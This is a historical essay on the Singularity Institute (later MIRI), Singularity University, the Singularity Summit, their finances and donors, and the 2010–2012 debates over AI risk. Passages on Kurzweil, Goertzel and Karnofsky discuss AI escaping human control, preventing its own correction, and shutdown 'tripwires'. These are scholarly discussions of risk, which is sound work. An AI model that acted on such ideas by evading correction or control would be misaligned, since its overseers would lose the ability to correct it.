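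| Sonia Arrison | Summit speaker, 2011 | Associate founder and trustee |
| Neil Jacobstein | Summit speaker, 2007 | President |
| Peter Norvig | Summit speaker, 2007 | Teacher |
| Susan Fonseca-Klein | Summit organiser, 2008 | Employee, paid $107,733 in 2011 |

Most of these people had a serious job in one organisation and a slight connection with the other. Pell and Arrison, for example, helped govern the university but only gave talks at the Summit. Fonseca-Klein is an exception, since she did practical work for both.

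Apart from Kurzweil, who sat on the Institute's board, Goertzel held the most senior position at the Institute of anyone who also taught or advised at the university. But he was an unusual representative of the Institute, because he worked there almost entirely on OpenCog, an open-source general AI project that the Institute had helped start with a grant. According to Timelines, he stepped down in 2010, after the Institute had lost interest in the project. Yudkowsky, Vassar and Salamon, who made the Institute's case about the dangers of AI, do not appear in the university's 2011 return, and neither do the Institute's main donors.

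### Kurzweil's seat on the board

The Institute listed Kurzweil as a director from about 2007 to 2010, but this tie meant very little in practice. For most of that period Kurzweil did not know he was on the board, and he probably attended one meeting at most. The board's minutes apparently point to a misunderstanding between him and Emerson, then the executive director.

Wikipedia still called him a director in April 2011, but the article seems to have been out of date. A comment that year under *SIAI—An Examination*, a review of the Institute's finances, described a board of five, made up of Vassar, Yudkowsky and "three major recent donors". Brandon Reinhart (2011), a LessWrong reader, wrote the review after going through the Institute's tax filings to decide whether to give it money.

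The Institute used Kurzweil's name for about three years, partly without his knowledge, and he had almost no say in what it did. His departure from the board is therefore poor evidence of a quarrel. He was a founder of Singularity University, however, and was still a trustee there in 2011.

### Thiel, Tallinn and their reasons for giving

Peter Thiel began supporting the Institute before the first Summit and helped to pay for it. On 20 December 2005 the Institute opened a two-month appeal in which he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. The donors reached the limit, so the appeal raised $200,000. Thiel joined the advisory board on 13 February 2006. According to Wikipedia, the Institute planned to spend the money on more staff, another research fellow and the Summit at Stanford.

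Thiel remained the largest known supporter for years. Reinhart found that three people gave the Institute $323,000 in 2007: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. In February 2011 the staff described their finances to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. Karnofsky (2011) recorded that the Institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. That would be between 36 and 50 per cent. The staff were giving rough figures, and the Institute's tax return for 2010 shows $756,000 in gifts, which would bring his share down to about a third. Either way, the Institute would have had to shrink if he had stopped giving.

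In 2009 Thiel said he feared that the singularity would come too slowly, while most of the Institute's researchers feared that AI would come before anyone knew how to make it safe. Either fear could be a reason to fund the Institute. Someone impatient for the wealth and longer lives that AI might bring has good reason to pay for safety work, because a disaster would prevent both. The Institute also still hoped to build a Friendly AI itself, so an impatient donor could see it as a slow but careful builder. Its staff told Karnofsky that such a project might one day cost several million dollars a year.

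This kind of support depends on the Institute advancing AI, or at least not hindering it. Thiel continued funding the Institute until 2015, and later became hostile to campaigners against AI risk.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype, came to the Institute by a different route. Its staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to its ideas and had not found one. This account comes from the recipient of his donations, and a few days of conversations would not settle whether the ideas were right, but it shows that he gave because the argument about danger had convinced him. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched donations to the Institute up to $125,000. Evans, who had found the Institute through its writings on AI, later chaired its board.

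By 2011, the Institute relied on one donor who wanted the singularity to come sooner and another who wanted it to be safe. Both could support the same research as long as nobody proposed slowing AI down.

### The theft

The Institute lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. It attributed the loss to a contractor on its tax return, but later said two former employees had taken the money. Amy Willey, who had started as an intern in September, uncovered the theft in November and became the Institute's chief compliance officer in December.

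Willey told Karnofsky that the Institute's gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794. The stolen money was therefore the equivalent of nearly a fifth of a year's income, and almost as much as Tallinn and Evans offered a year later. The Institute pressed criminal charges, and in 2012 it won court judgments requiring both people to repay everything. By July of that year it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

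Readers of Reinhart's review debated whether the theft reflected badly on the Institute's competence. One called it embarrassing that an organisation devoted to protecting humanity had failed to protect itself from such an ordinary risk. Another thought code was not much harder to steal than money, and asked how the Institute would guard a dangerous AI design. A third replied that Yudkowsky's AI work was separate from the rest of the organisation, and that people more often accused him of too much secrecy than too little.

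The Institute had no dangerous design to steal, so the second worry was about the future. The first was fair, because for some time nobody at the Institute had been watching its bank accounts closely enough. By 2011 board members could check the accounts online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings. How well the Institute watched its money mattered to a donor deciding whether to trust it with more, though it had no bearing on whether the Institute was right about AI.

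### What each organisation earned

The table compares figures from the two organisations' tax returns, in thousands of dollars. The Institute's figures come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the database of nonprofits run by the news organisation ProPublica. The university's come from its 2011 return, which includes some figures for the previous year.

| Organisation and year | Gifts | Fees and tickets | Total revenue | Spending |
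|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, 2010 | 756 | 159 | 915 | 645 |
| Institute, 2011 | 664 | 282 | 946 | 956 |
| Institute, 2012 | 1,006 | 295 | 1,634 | 1,314 |
| University, 2010 | 2,122 | 2,441 | 4,605 | 3,428 |
| University, 2011 | 1,475 | 2,919 | 4,445 | 4,269 |

The Institute's total for 2012 includes $332,000 from the sale of assets. Until 2009, all its income under "fees and tickets" came from the Summit. Most of it probably did after that too, though by 2011 the Institute was also running rationality courses.

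The Summit lost money at first. Reinhart found that the 2007 meeting had cost $101,577, about twice what it earned from tickets. In early 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive", but a slight surplus could not pay for much research. Many people seem to have got in cheaply or for nothing. If about 800 people attended in 2010, the usual number by MIRI's account, that year's income of $159,000 comes to roughly $200 each, while a weekend ticket had cost $498 the year before.

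In a 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute described the Summit as "growing as a source of funding". Fees and tickets did bring in 78 per cent more in 2011 than in 2010, but gifts fell that year and spending rose by nearly half, leaving the Institute with a deficit of about $9,000.

The Institute was also cheap to run. In early 2011 Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. Some of the visiting fellows, who came for a few months to work on its problems, received only room and board. The Institute did not have many small donors and its conference did not lose money, both contrary to what Reinhart had expected. He thought the Institute was managing its money well but depended too heavily on a few people.

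The university had more varied sources of income. Fees made up about two-thirds of its revenue in 2011. The executive courses took in $1,464,000 and cost $759,000 to run, leaving $705,000 for overheads and other expenses. This surplus was larger than the total gifts the Institute received that year. The summer course for graduates, which received most of the university's publicity, lost $153,000.

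Companies supplied some of the university's other funding. Autodesk, which makes design software, became a corporate founder in February 2010, and according to Wikipedia Nokia became the fifth that November. Executives from both companies were among the trustees in 2011. The Institute had also put major donors on its board, but they were individuals with a personal interest in AI, while the university's sponsors were businesses interested in new technology. Companies like Nokia had little reason to fund the Institute, which had nothing to sell them and warned against a technology they hoped to use.

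### How DeepMind found its first investor

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were about to found a company to build AGI, both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Hassabis, a British neuroscientist who had earlier designed computer games, described a middle way between two older approaches, writing down the rules of thought by hand and copying the brain's wiring in detail. He wanted to find out how the brain processes information and then write programs that worked on the same principles.

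Hassabis needed an investor who would not be put off by so distant a goal, and Thiel had been funding conversations about AGI for nearly five years. According to Hal Hodson's 2019 account in *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*, when Hassabis got to talk to Thiel, he began with chess, which both had played seriously when young, instead of his business plan. He suggested that the game has lasted because the bishop and the knight are so well balanced. They have about the same value but move in completely different ways, so exchanging one for the other changes the game without clearly favouring either player. Thiel was interested, and Hassabis got to make a proper pitch.

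Thiel invested £1.4 million of the first £2 million that DeepMind raised. Other reports say $2.25 million, nearly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. His investment was about nine times what he had given the Institute in the year to February 2011, and well over twice the Institute's whole revenue for 2010. Unlike a gift, an investment can make a profit, so the sums do not measure how much he cared about each organization. But they fit the worry he had expressed in 2009 that the singularity would come too slowly, since DeepMind meant to speed it up.

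It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Summit. Hassabis wanted to meet Thiel in particular and might have found another way. But few investors in 2010 would have taken a plan to build AGI seriously, and the Institute had brought one of those few together with two people who had such a plan.

It is even harder to say whether the meeting served the Institute's purpose. DeepMind's founders knew the argument that AI was dangerous, and in 2011 Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. If someone was going to build AGI anyway, as Emerson had argued in 2006, it was better for the builders to have heard the warning. But DeepMind also sped up the race to build AGI. Google bought it in 2014, and OpenAI's founders started their laboratory the following year partly because they did not want Google to be so far ahead. The Institute had wanted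 more time to solve the problem of Friendly AI, and DeepMind, which its conference had helped to fund, probably left it with less.

### Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute

The Summit also reportedly helped to interest Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the risks of AI. He spoke at the New York meeting in 2011 on the future of life in the universe, so he was already thinking about the very long term, and the Summit can at most have drawn his attention to AI. Other people could also have done this, including Tallinn. In 2014 Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, especially AI.

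In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the new organisation $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Singularity Institute's combined revenue for 2010, 2011 and 2012 was about $3.5 million. If the Summit helped even slightly to change Tegmark's interests, that may have done more for AI safety than all its ticket sales. But the benefit went to the field as a whole, and the Institute could not have used it to pay salaries.

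### What the audience was worth

The Summit let cautious outsiders look into the subject without first endorsing the Institute. In a June 2010 post for GiveWell (2010), the author called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that so many people laughed at the discussion. He did not think the Institute was a good use of a donor's money, but he planned to go to that year's Summit and encouraged interested readers to do the same.

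The speakers' reputations were less useful. The Singularity Institute (2009) had announced talks by Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasts, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was to speak on the mathematics of beauty. Such speakers made the conference respectable, but appearing there did not mean that they endorsed the Institute's plan to build Friendly AI. Karnofsky told the staff in 2011 that many impressive people had loose connections with the Institute through the Summit, but few of them explicitly supported its mission or thought that it could succeed. The staff answered that some impressive people did support them, and gave Thiel and Tallinn as the main examples. Both were donors whose interest in the Institute had not come from a famous speaker.

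The Institute's 2011 plan nevertheless cited Kurzweil and Norvig as examples of the Summit's prestigious speakers. Both men could attract large audiences, but neither had argued the Institute's case at the Summit, and agreeing with them gave listeners no particular reason to donate to the Institute.

Reinhart was more hopeful. He thought the Summit made strange ideas seem less shocking, so that experts who feared ridicule might start to work on them, and that losing the conference "would be a blow to ensuring a safe future". Chalmers and Tegmark are some evidence for this. Both were established academics who spoke at the Summit and later did much to make the subject respectable. But such effects take years and are hard to trace, and a nonprofit with less than a year's expenses in the bank could not easily wait for them.

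The university could turn the same audience into income much faster. The Summit had already provided several of its teachers and the stage for its announcement in 2008. The Summit also attracted likely customers for an executive course, such as the hedge-fund managers who flew in from London in 2009. One place on a seven-day course, at the full price of $12,000, brought in about as much as 24 weekend tickets at $498. If one in a hundred of the Summit's 800 visitors had taken the course, the university would have earned $96,000, about a third of what the Institute received in fees and tickets in 2012.

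## Disputes over risk and purpose, 2010 to 2012

Thiel and Kurzweil were the Institute's best-known supporters, but in May 2012 Karnofsky wrote that he thought both disagreed with it. He had watched them speak at Singularity Summits. Thiel seemed to believe that faster innovation was good in general, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky agreed with what he had heard from both men, and he suspected they supported the Institute because of the Summit or because it encouraged interest in ambitious technology. By then Goertzel, the Institute's former director of research, had publicly rejected its central claim, and Muehlhauser, its new executive director, was changing how it spent its time.

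### Kurzweil's defence against dangerous AI

Kurzweil devoted a long chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to the promise and peril of new technology. He took the dangers of engineered viruses, self-replicating nanotechnology and hostile AI seriously. He proposed defending against the first two with technology of the same kind, such as quicker development of antiviral drugs and a nanotechnological immune system. But Kurzweil (2024) later pointed out in *The Promise and Peril of AI* that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also help someone carry one out.

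He had no such defence against AI itself. Hibbard's *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* quoted Kurzweil's statement that "there is no purely technical strategy" that would work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way round the measures of a lesser one. Kurzweil relied instead on gradual development, in which many companies and laboratories would build AI in small steps and customers would reject the harmful ones. He also expected people to merge with the machines, so he thought AI would be part of human society and reflect human values.

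Hibbard replied that designers could build a greater intelligence that did not want to get round its controls. The Institute had the same hope for Friendly AI. Kurzweil knew the Institute's argument, since in the same chapter he mentioned Yudkowsky's warning that nobody could recall a self-improving AI, so its makers would have to get it right the first time.

Muehlhauser and Salamon gave a fuller answer in a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They thought that specifying what humans value might be extraordinarily difficult, because human preferences are complicated and a small omission can ruin the result. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine that shared every human value except the wish for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted that teaching a machine by reward and punishment would be any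 easier. If they were right, a machine would not acquire good goals just by living in a decent society.

Kurzweil's gradual process of correction also needs time. Suppose customers and regulators take two years to notice and fix a harmful fault. If AI's capability doubles every two years, the faulty systems will be twice as capable by then. If it doubles every month, they will be about 17 million times as capable and may be able to prevent the correction. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought a rapid rise plausible, for much the same reasons Salamon had given at the 2009 Summit.

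Yudkowsky had another objection to relying on the market. He told Horgan that a good outcome would take hard work that the key actors might have no immediate incentive to do. Customers can refuse a product that harms them, but they have less reason to refuse one whose dangers fall on everybody or appear only in a later version.

Kurzweil's position is strongest if AI arrives slowly and many people help develop it. To some extent this has happened. Language models are trained on human writing, so they learn a good deal about what people value, and companies release them in stages, so users find many of the faults. But a model can learn what people value without acting on it, so companies still have to train their models to behave well, with imperfect results.

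### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was trying to build AGI, so the Institute's view of the danger affected him directly. In October 2010 he explained why he disagreed with it in a blog post, which IEET also published. Readers influenced by the Institute had filled the comments on an earlier post about his project. Several had written that creating AGI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone, and one compared it to committing the Holocaust.

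He was still an adviser to the Institute, had enjoyed all the Summits, and praised the Institute for inviting speakers who disagreed with it. But he objected to one of its beliefs, which he called the "Scary Idea": that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this belief, so he put one together from four premises:

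1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to turn quickly into something with little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a machine that does not respect humans' right to exist.

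He accepted that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with other beings. He rejected the second because human values had already changed a great deal and taken many forms, which suggested they were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent human, and he expected gradual progress up to that point. He had no strong view on the fourth premise and thought people would learn the answer by experimenting with early AGI systems.

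In his post for IEET, Goertzel also questioned whether anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a program applies to a real machine only if certain assumptions about physics hold, and physicists have revised their theories before. Nobody knew how to define "safety" as a mathematically precise goal. He also expected any general intelligence running on a realistic amount of computing power to be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

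He proposed starting with early-stage systems, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Humanity could then decide, with much better knowledge, whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. He worried more about malicious people using early AGI than about a hard takeoff. He also argued that delay would do harm because AGI could help cure diseases, and wrote that anyone who avoided creating it out of speculative fear was "killing my grandma".

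Supporters of the Institute answered that Goertzel had misread the second premise. They worried less that good values would drift than that programmers would never get them into the machine, because programmers underestimate how complicated the values are and settle for crude substitutes. This is a good reply, because the changes in human values that Goertzel had in mind all took place in human brains, and we can infer little from them about a mind that starts without one. His own plan also depended on the early systems being too weak to take off. He acknowledged this, but thought a takeoff from an artificial toddler was very unlikely.

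Muehlhauser and Goertzel began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (January 2012) with what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course and that the right technology could prevent involuntary death. Goertzel found it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, but he did not accept that ordinary AGI research would probably lead to one.

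The remaining disagreement was mostly about how large the risk was. If, for example, the chance of a hard takeoff is 40 per cent and the chance that it would then kill everyone is 50 per cent, the risk is 20 per cent. That is too low to count as "highly likely", as the Scary Idea requires, but far higher than most people would accept from any technology. Goertzel's objections are therefore better reasons to doubt the Institute's confidence than to neglect safety, and he himself called the ethics of AGI a very important problem.

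The degree still mattered in practice. Goertzel observed that anyone who fully accepted the idea should neither build AGI nor publish theories about how to build it, and he gave this as the reason the Institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work. People who believed this could run a conference with Singularity University's founders, but they could hardly help the university speed up AI.

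### Karnofsky's three objections

According to Timelines, Karnofsky published his review on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Institute, and he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. He had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and had argued with the Institute's supporters for more than a year.

Karnofsky first objected that an AGI built to be Friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent if the Institute switched one on, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument for the safety of its design. The definition of safety might be wrong, for example, or the machine might have a false picture of the world. He cited a comment on *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* by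 Wei Dai, who had worked on cryptography. Dai had pointed out that researchers had spent decades learning to prove codes secure, yet mistakes still turned up in the proofs and in the definitions of security.

His second objection was that the Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps compares possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool and that AGI probably could too. A tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, and it could help people work out how to make agents safe. He feared the Institute was increasing the risk by encouraging people to focus on agents.

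Karnofsky's third objection was that too many things had to happen the way the Institute expected. Specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any earlier theory of Friendliness would be useless. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, and thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter. He had raised the same difficulty with Tallinn in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. When Tallinn admitted that their value was hard to judge without knowing how much would change before anyone needed them, Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue.

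Karnofsky put the chance that the theory would matter below 10 per cent, and the chance that it would work also below 10 per cent. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of both is below 1 per cent. Supporters often told him that the stakes justified a donation even if the probability of success was tiny. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, an argument in which an enormous prize outweighs any improbability, and noted that Vassar and Yudkowsky did not accept such arguments either. Muehlhauser replied that the probability was not tiny. Neither side could do much to establish the probability, and Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his first estimate.

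The Institute had a better answer on tools. It argued that someone who follows a plan too complicated to understand is not really in control, so the makers of a powerful tool would need much the same expertise as the makers of a safe agent. Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent, because agents are more powerful. In the comments on Karnofsky's review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described routinely turning tools into agents, by writing a program to answer a question and then letting it act with as little human input as possible once its answers were reliable. Karnofsky was right that powerful AI could start out as a tool, but AI companies have since turned language models from tools that answered questions into agents that carry out long tasks.

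Muehlhauser replied to the third objection that the Institute wanted a team of experts on the whole problem, who would also judge which research was likely to stay relevant. The case for such a team did not depend on an intelligence explosion, because with enough hardware, copying alone could produce billions of AIs.

Karnofsky answered that a broader mission called for a more impressive organisation. A donor can check whether a group has solved a specific problem, but has to trust the judgement of a group that aims to reduce AI risk in general.

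### The Institute as an organisation

For this reason, the part of the review about the Institute itself mattered at least as much as the part about AI. Karnofsky had read a very large share of the Institute's publications and found no clear answer to any of his three objections. He considered this a bad sign in an organisation whose main goals included warning people about AI. As in 2011, he found its endorsements unimpressive, though clear public support from Thiel and Kurzweil would have changed his mind a little.

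Karnofsky wanted the Institute to test itself, since few nonprofits get the kind of feedback that customers give a business. He suggested that the staff try something outsiders would recognise as a success, such as a harmless but useful commercial invention. He thought they set themselves vague goals, such as publishing more papers, and took more interest in people naturally drawn to the Institute than in its critics.

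He was most sceptical of the staff's apparent belief that they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he compared them to essays on the qualities of a good basketball player, which can be enjoyable without showing that their author can play. He knew of no achievements that would make the staff's belief convincing. He feared that the belief did harm because, when people rejected the Institute's arguments, the staff seemed to conclude that those people were less rational instead of improving the arguments, as they should have.

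Karnofsky also saw little connection between the Institute's goals and its daily work. It published few papers per person, its core staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky was writing popular books. In February 2011 the staff had told Karnofsky that Vassar, then the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet, but it is unclear how this would have made AI safer.

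His last complaint was about the theft of 2009, which he called a major failure of hiring or internal controls. He had found no satisfactory public explanation from the Institute. A reader commented on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that a friend studying accounting would never donate to an organisation without an outside audit, and that the two of them had found no sign of one at the Institute. The Institute had promised audited accounts in its August 2011 plan.

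Karnofsky advised people who wanted to reduce existential risk to put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor can recommend grants later. He thought withholding money from the Institute would help its mission more than donating would, because it would push the staff to improve. He also praised their sincerity and said he would not be surprised if the new leadership made progress.

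Many LessWrong readers agreed with him. One reader started a separate discussion, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, about this part of the review. The first comment there was "Harsh but true." Another reader, who had often heard on the site that donating to the Institute was a good idea, found Karnofsky's case against it persuasive.

After reading a draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in the Institute's writing. In his later reply he admitted that the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He thought the staff, himself included, were more rational than most people but had often overestimated how rational they were, and that the leaders had often been irrational about developing the organisation.

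He did not concede every point. He argued that a commercial product would distract the Institute from its research. He also defended the years of movement-building, since the Institute had to find money and talented people before it could start a Friendly AI team. He named the Summit, the Sequences and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction as the three main successes of that work. The Summit had brought in Chalmers and a donor, Tomer Kagan, who joined the board. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough.

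Muehlhauser was blunter in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He had no management experience, and had solved almost every problem by reading expert advice, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that the Institute seemed to have tried "every method except the method of trying". Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

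One reader wondered whether an organisation that had ignored the standard books on running a nonprofit might also be missing the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. This was a reasonable question for a donor who could not check the technical arguments. Another reader, who had watched the Wikimedia Foundation and other charities grow, said that most take years to develop from a group of enthusiasts into a professional organisation.

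### From movement-building to research

Muehlhauser became an intern at the Institute in April 2011 and spent more than 100 hours on its first strategic plan, which the board approved that summer. He joined the research staff in September and became executive director in November. Around the same time, Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows programme, left for a business opportunity, Louie Helm became director of development and Carl Shulman joined as a researcher, as Muehlhauser explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. Vassar left in 2012 to found MetaMed, a company that gave personalised medical advice.

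Most of these changes came before Karnofsky's review, so it did not cause them, although he had raised some of the same complaints with the staff in February 2011. *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), which announced the plan, presented it as part of an effort to be more open. Muehlhauser also published monthly progress reports. He would not publish board minutes, because readers would see decisions without the reasons for them.

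In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Singularity Institute set itself three tasks: to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, to attract more people and money, and to run itself better. Yudkowsky was to finish his books and return to research. If donations rose by $500,000, the Institute would hire two more full-time researchers and hold a summer programme for very gifted mathematics students. It also wanted another organisation to take over rationality training so it could concentrate on Friendly AI.

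The Institute planned to keep the Summit, which was one of its four top priorities for 2011 and 2012. It thought the conference could keep growing without extra money, and hoped to find corporate sponsors and hold more Summits abroad. Tallinn had told Karnofsky that the conference was a good place to discuss and spread ideas about AI risk.

When Muehlhauser invited questions after his appointment, one reader told him that essentially no academics believed the Institute was doing high-quality research. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he believed it was. Shulman added that Chalmers regarded the Institute's work on decision theory as a major advance, but was frustrated that it had not done more to present the work to academics. Another reader asked which research problem the Institute would give a mathematician as able as Terence Tao if he offered to work for free,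 a question it would need to answer if it was going to spend most of its money on mathematics.

The Institute spun off its rationality training first. It had run two training camps in 2011, and in May 2012, three days before Karnofsky's review, it announced that the new organisation would be called the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). By December CFAR was separate and planning its own fundraising. After the split, CFAR could sell courses and learn from its customers, the kind of feedback Karnofsky had recommended, and the Institute no longer had to justify rationality classes as work on AI.

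In November 2012 the Institute held a week-long workshop on the mathematics of Friendly AI, partly to find out how large a research team should be. It reported in its December newsletter that the workshop had produced a significant result, which the four participants thought would be worth one to three published papers. The Institute had also given Hibbard a $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended behaviour in AI and made him a research associate, although six years earlier he had called its plan very unlikely to work.

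In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox (2013), a supporter who had followed the Institute since 2005, approved of the changes. He thought rationality training had helped with recruiting but distracted from saving humanity from AI. He had a similar complaint about the Summit, which he called "more SU-like than SI-like". Most speakers talked about whatever technology interested them, and even the Institute's own people often strayed from the intelligence explosion.

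Muehlhauser disagreed with Fox about the training, replying that the Institute's writings on AI had attracted some good people, including Fox, but not enough. Yudkowsky had therefore set out to build a community of people who reasoned carefully, and the Institute had returned to AI once that community existed. Muehlhauser did not dispute what Fox had written about the Summit. Another donor had found it "bizarre" to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the Institute, and expected to donate more now that the conference was gone.

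## The sale of the Summit and the change of name, 2012 to 2013

Singularity University first approached the Singularity Institute about buying the Summit in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). In August 2011 the Institute had still planned to keep the Summit and hold more conferences abroad. The approach came more than four months before Karnofsky published his review, so his criticism can't have started the talks, though it may have made the Institute more eager to complete the sale.

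### A deal that took a year

The university made its approach at about the time Muehlhauser became executive director. In the January newsletter, he wrote that Vassar had resigned more than a year earlier, which would also be around the end of 2011. Timelines dates Vassar's departure to 2012. Vassar stayed on the board, and Muehlhauser credited him with building the Summit into something the university wanted to own. He called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit", using the investors' term for selling a start-up.

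The Institute held the 2012 Summit in October as usual. In November Singularity University, which was changing from a nonprofit into a company, bought Singularity Hub, a technology news website. The university announced its purchase of the Summit on 6 December.

The Institute explained the sale to its donors on 19 December and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. Muehlhauser announced its new website, intelligence.org, on 28 February. The old address, singularity.org, still forwarded visitors to the new site on 4 July, but the university was running singularity.org by 4 August.

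### What the university bought

In its press release, Singularity University (2012) listed the "Singularity Institute" brand and the domain singularity.org along with the Summit, so the Institute had sold its own name. The Institute would continue under a new name, still to be chosen, and would co-produce the Summit "in some succeeding years".

The Institute had bought the domain fairly recently from a private owner who kept a small site there with links to relevant organisations. By July 2011 the address led to the Institute's list of frequently asked questions about the singularity, and in June 2012 the Institute moved its main website there. It gave up the domain about a year later.

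The opening paragraph of the press release credits the Singularity Institute with founding the Summit, but the last paragraph about the conference credits Thiel and Kurzweil, who was by then the university's chancellor. Neither paragraph mentions Emerson, who had once claimed to have created the Summit himself.

MIRI described the Summit on its website as an annual conference that it produced with the university, but no Summit took place in 2013, according to the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The Institute had also lost the people who knew how to run one. Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, married and moved to Michigan at the end of 2012, and Anissimov, the media director, left in January. Timelines records that the university did not continue the Summit's original tradition. Some of the Summit's character passed instead to EA Global, a conference for people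 who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, which Willey later organised in some years.

### The price

Neither organisation announced a price. MIRI's newsletter described the proceeds only as "a sizable chunk of funding". ProPublica's summaries of the Institute's tax returns give the closest available figures, but don't specify what the Institute sold. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

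| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 664 | 1,006 | 1,329 |
| Fees and tickets | 282 | 295 | 1 |
| Sales of assets | 0 | 332 | 366 |
| Spending | 956 | 1,314 | 702 |
| Surplus or deficit | −9 | 320 | 1,020 |

The Institute reported nothing from asset sales in 2010 or 2011, and $332,324 for the year in which the deal closed. The sale of the Summit is the obvious explanation for most or all of that sum. The reported figures are sale prices minus the assets' value in the accounts, since some later figures are negative. A conference the Institute had built itself probably had little or no value in the accounts, so the gain should be close to the price.

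The 2013 figure is harder to interpret because that year the programmer Jed McCaleb gave MIRI XRP, a cryptocurrency, then worth $525,000. By 27 March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of the coins for some $227,000, according to its *2013 in Review* (2014). If MIRI had recorded the coins at their original value, that quarter would have been listed at about $131,000, and the sales would have produced a gain of about $96,000. Even if all the sales took place in 2013, some $270,000 of that year's gain must have come from another source. A second payment from the university is possible, especially since the domain changed hands that summer.

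On these assumptions, the price was about $330,000 if the university paid everything in 2012, and about $600,000 if it also paid the unexplained part of the 2013 figure. Both numbers are inferences, and another, unreported sale could make either wrong.

Even at the lower estimate of $332,324, the sale kept the Institute from ending 2012 with a deficit of about $12,000, which would have been its second in a row. The sum was also slightly more than the Institute took in from fees and tickets that year, and most of the ticket money went on running the conference. The Summit made only a slight surplus. At $30,000 a year, a generous guess, it would have needed eleven years to earn as much. The university could easily afford the price, since its executive courses had produced a surplus of $705,000 in 2011, more than twice the lower estimate.

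The Institute promised to put most of the money into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", and said it still needed donations to pay for daily operations. It was then running an appeal in which several large donors would match up to $115,000 in gifts. By 9 January other donors had given $93,000, and the Institute had moved the deadline from 5 to 20 January. Reserving money for researchers whom a charity would have hired anyway frees other money for rent and salaries, so a separate fund limits its spending less than it may seem to. Still, MIRI did hire researchers, and by the spring of 2014 it had three working full-time on Friendly AI.

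### What each side wanted

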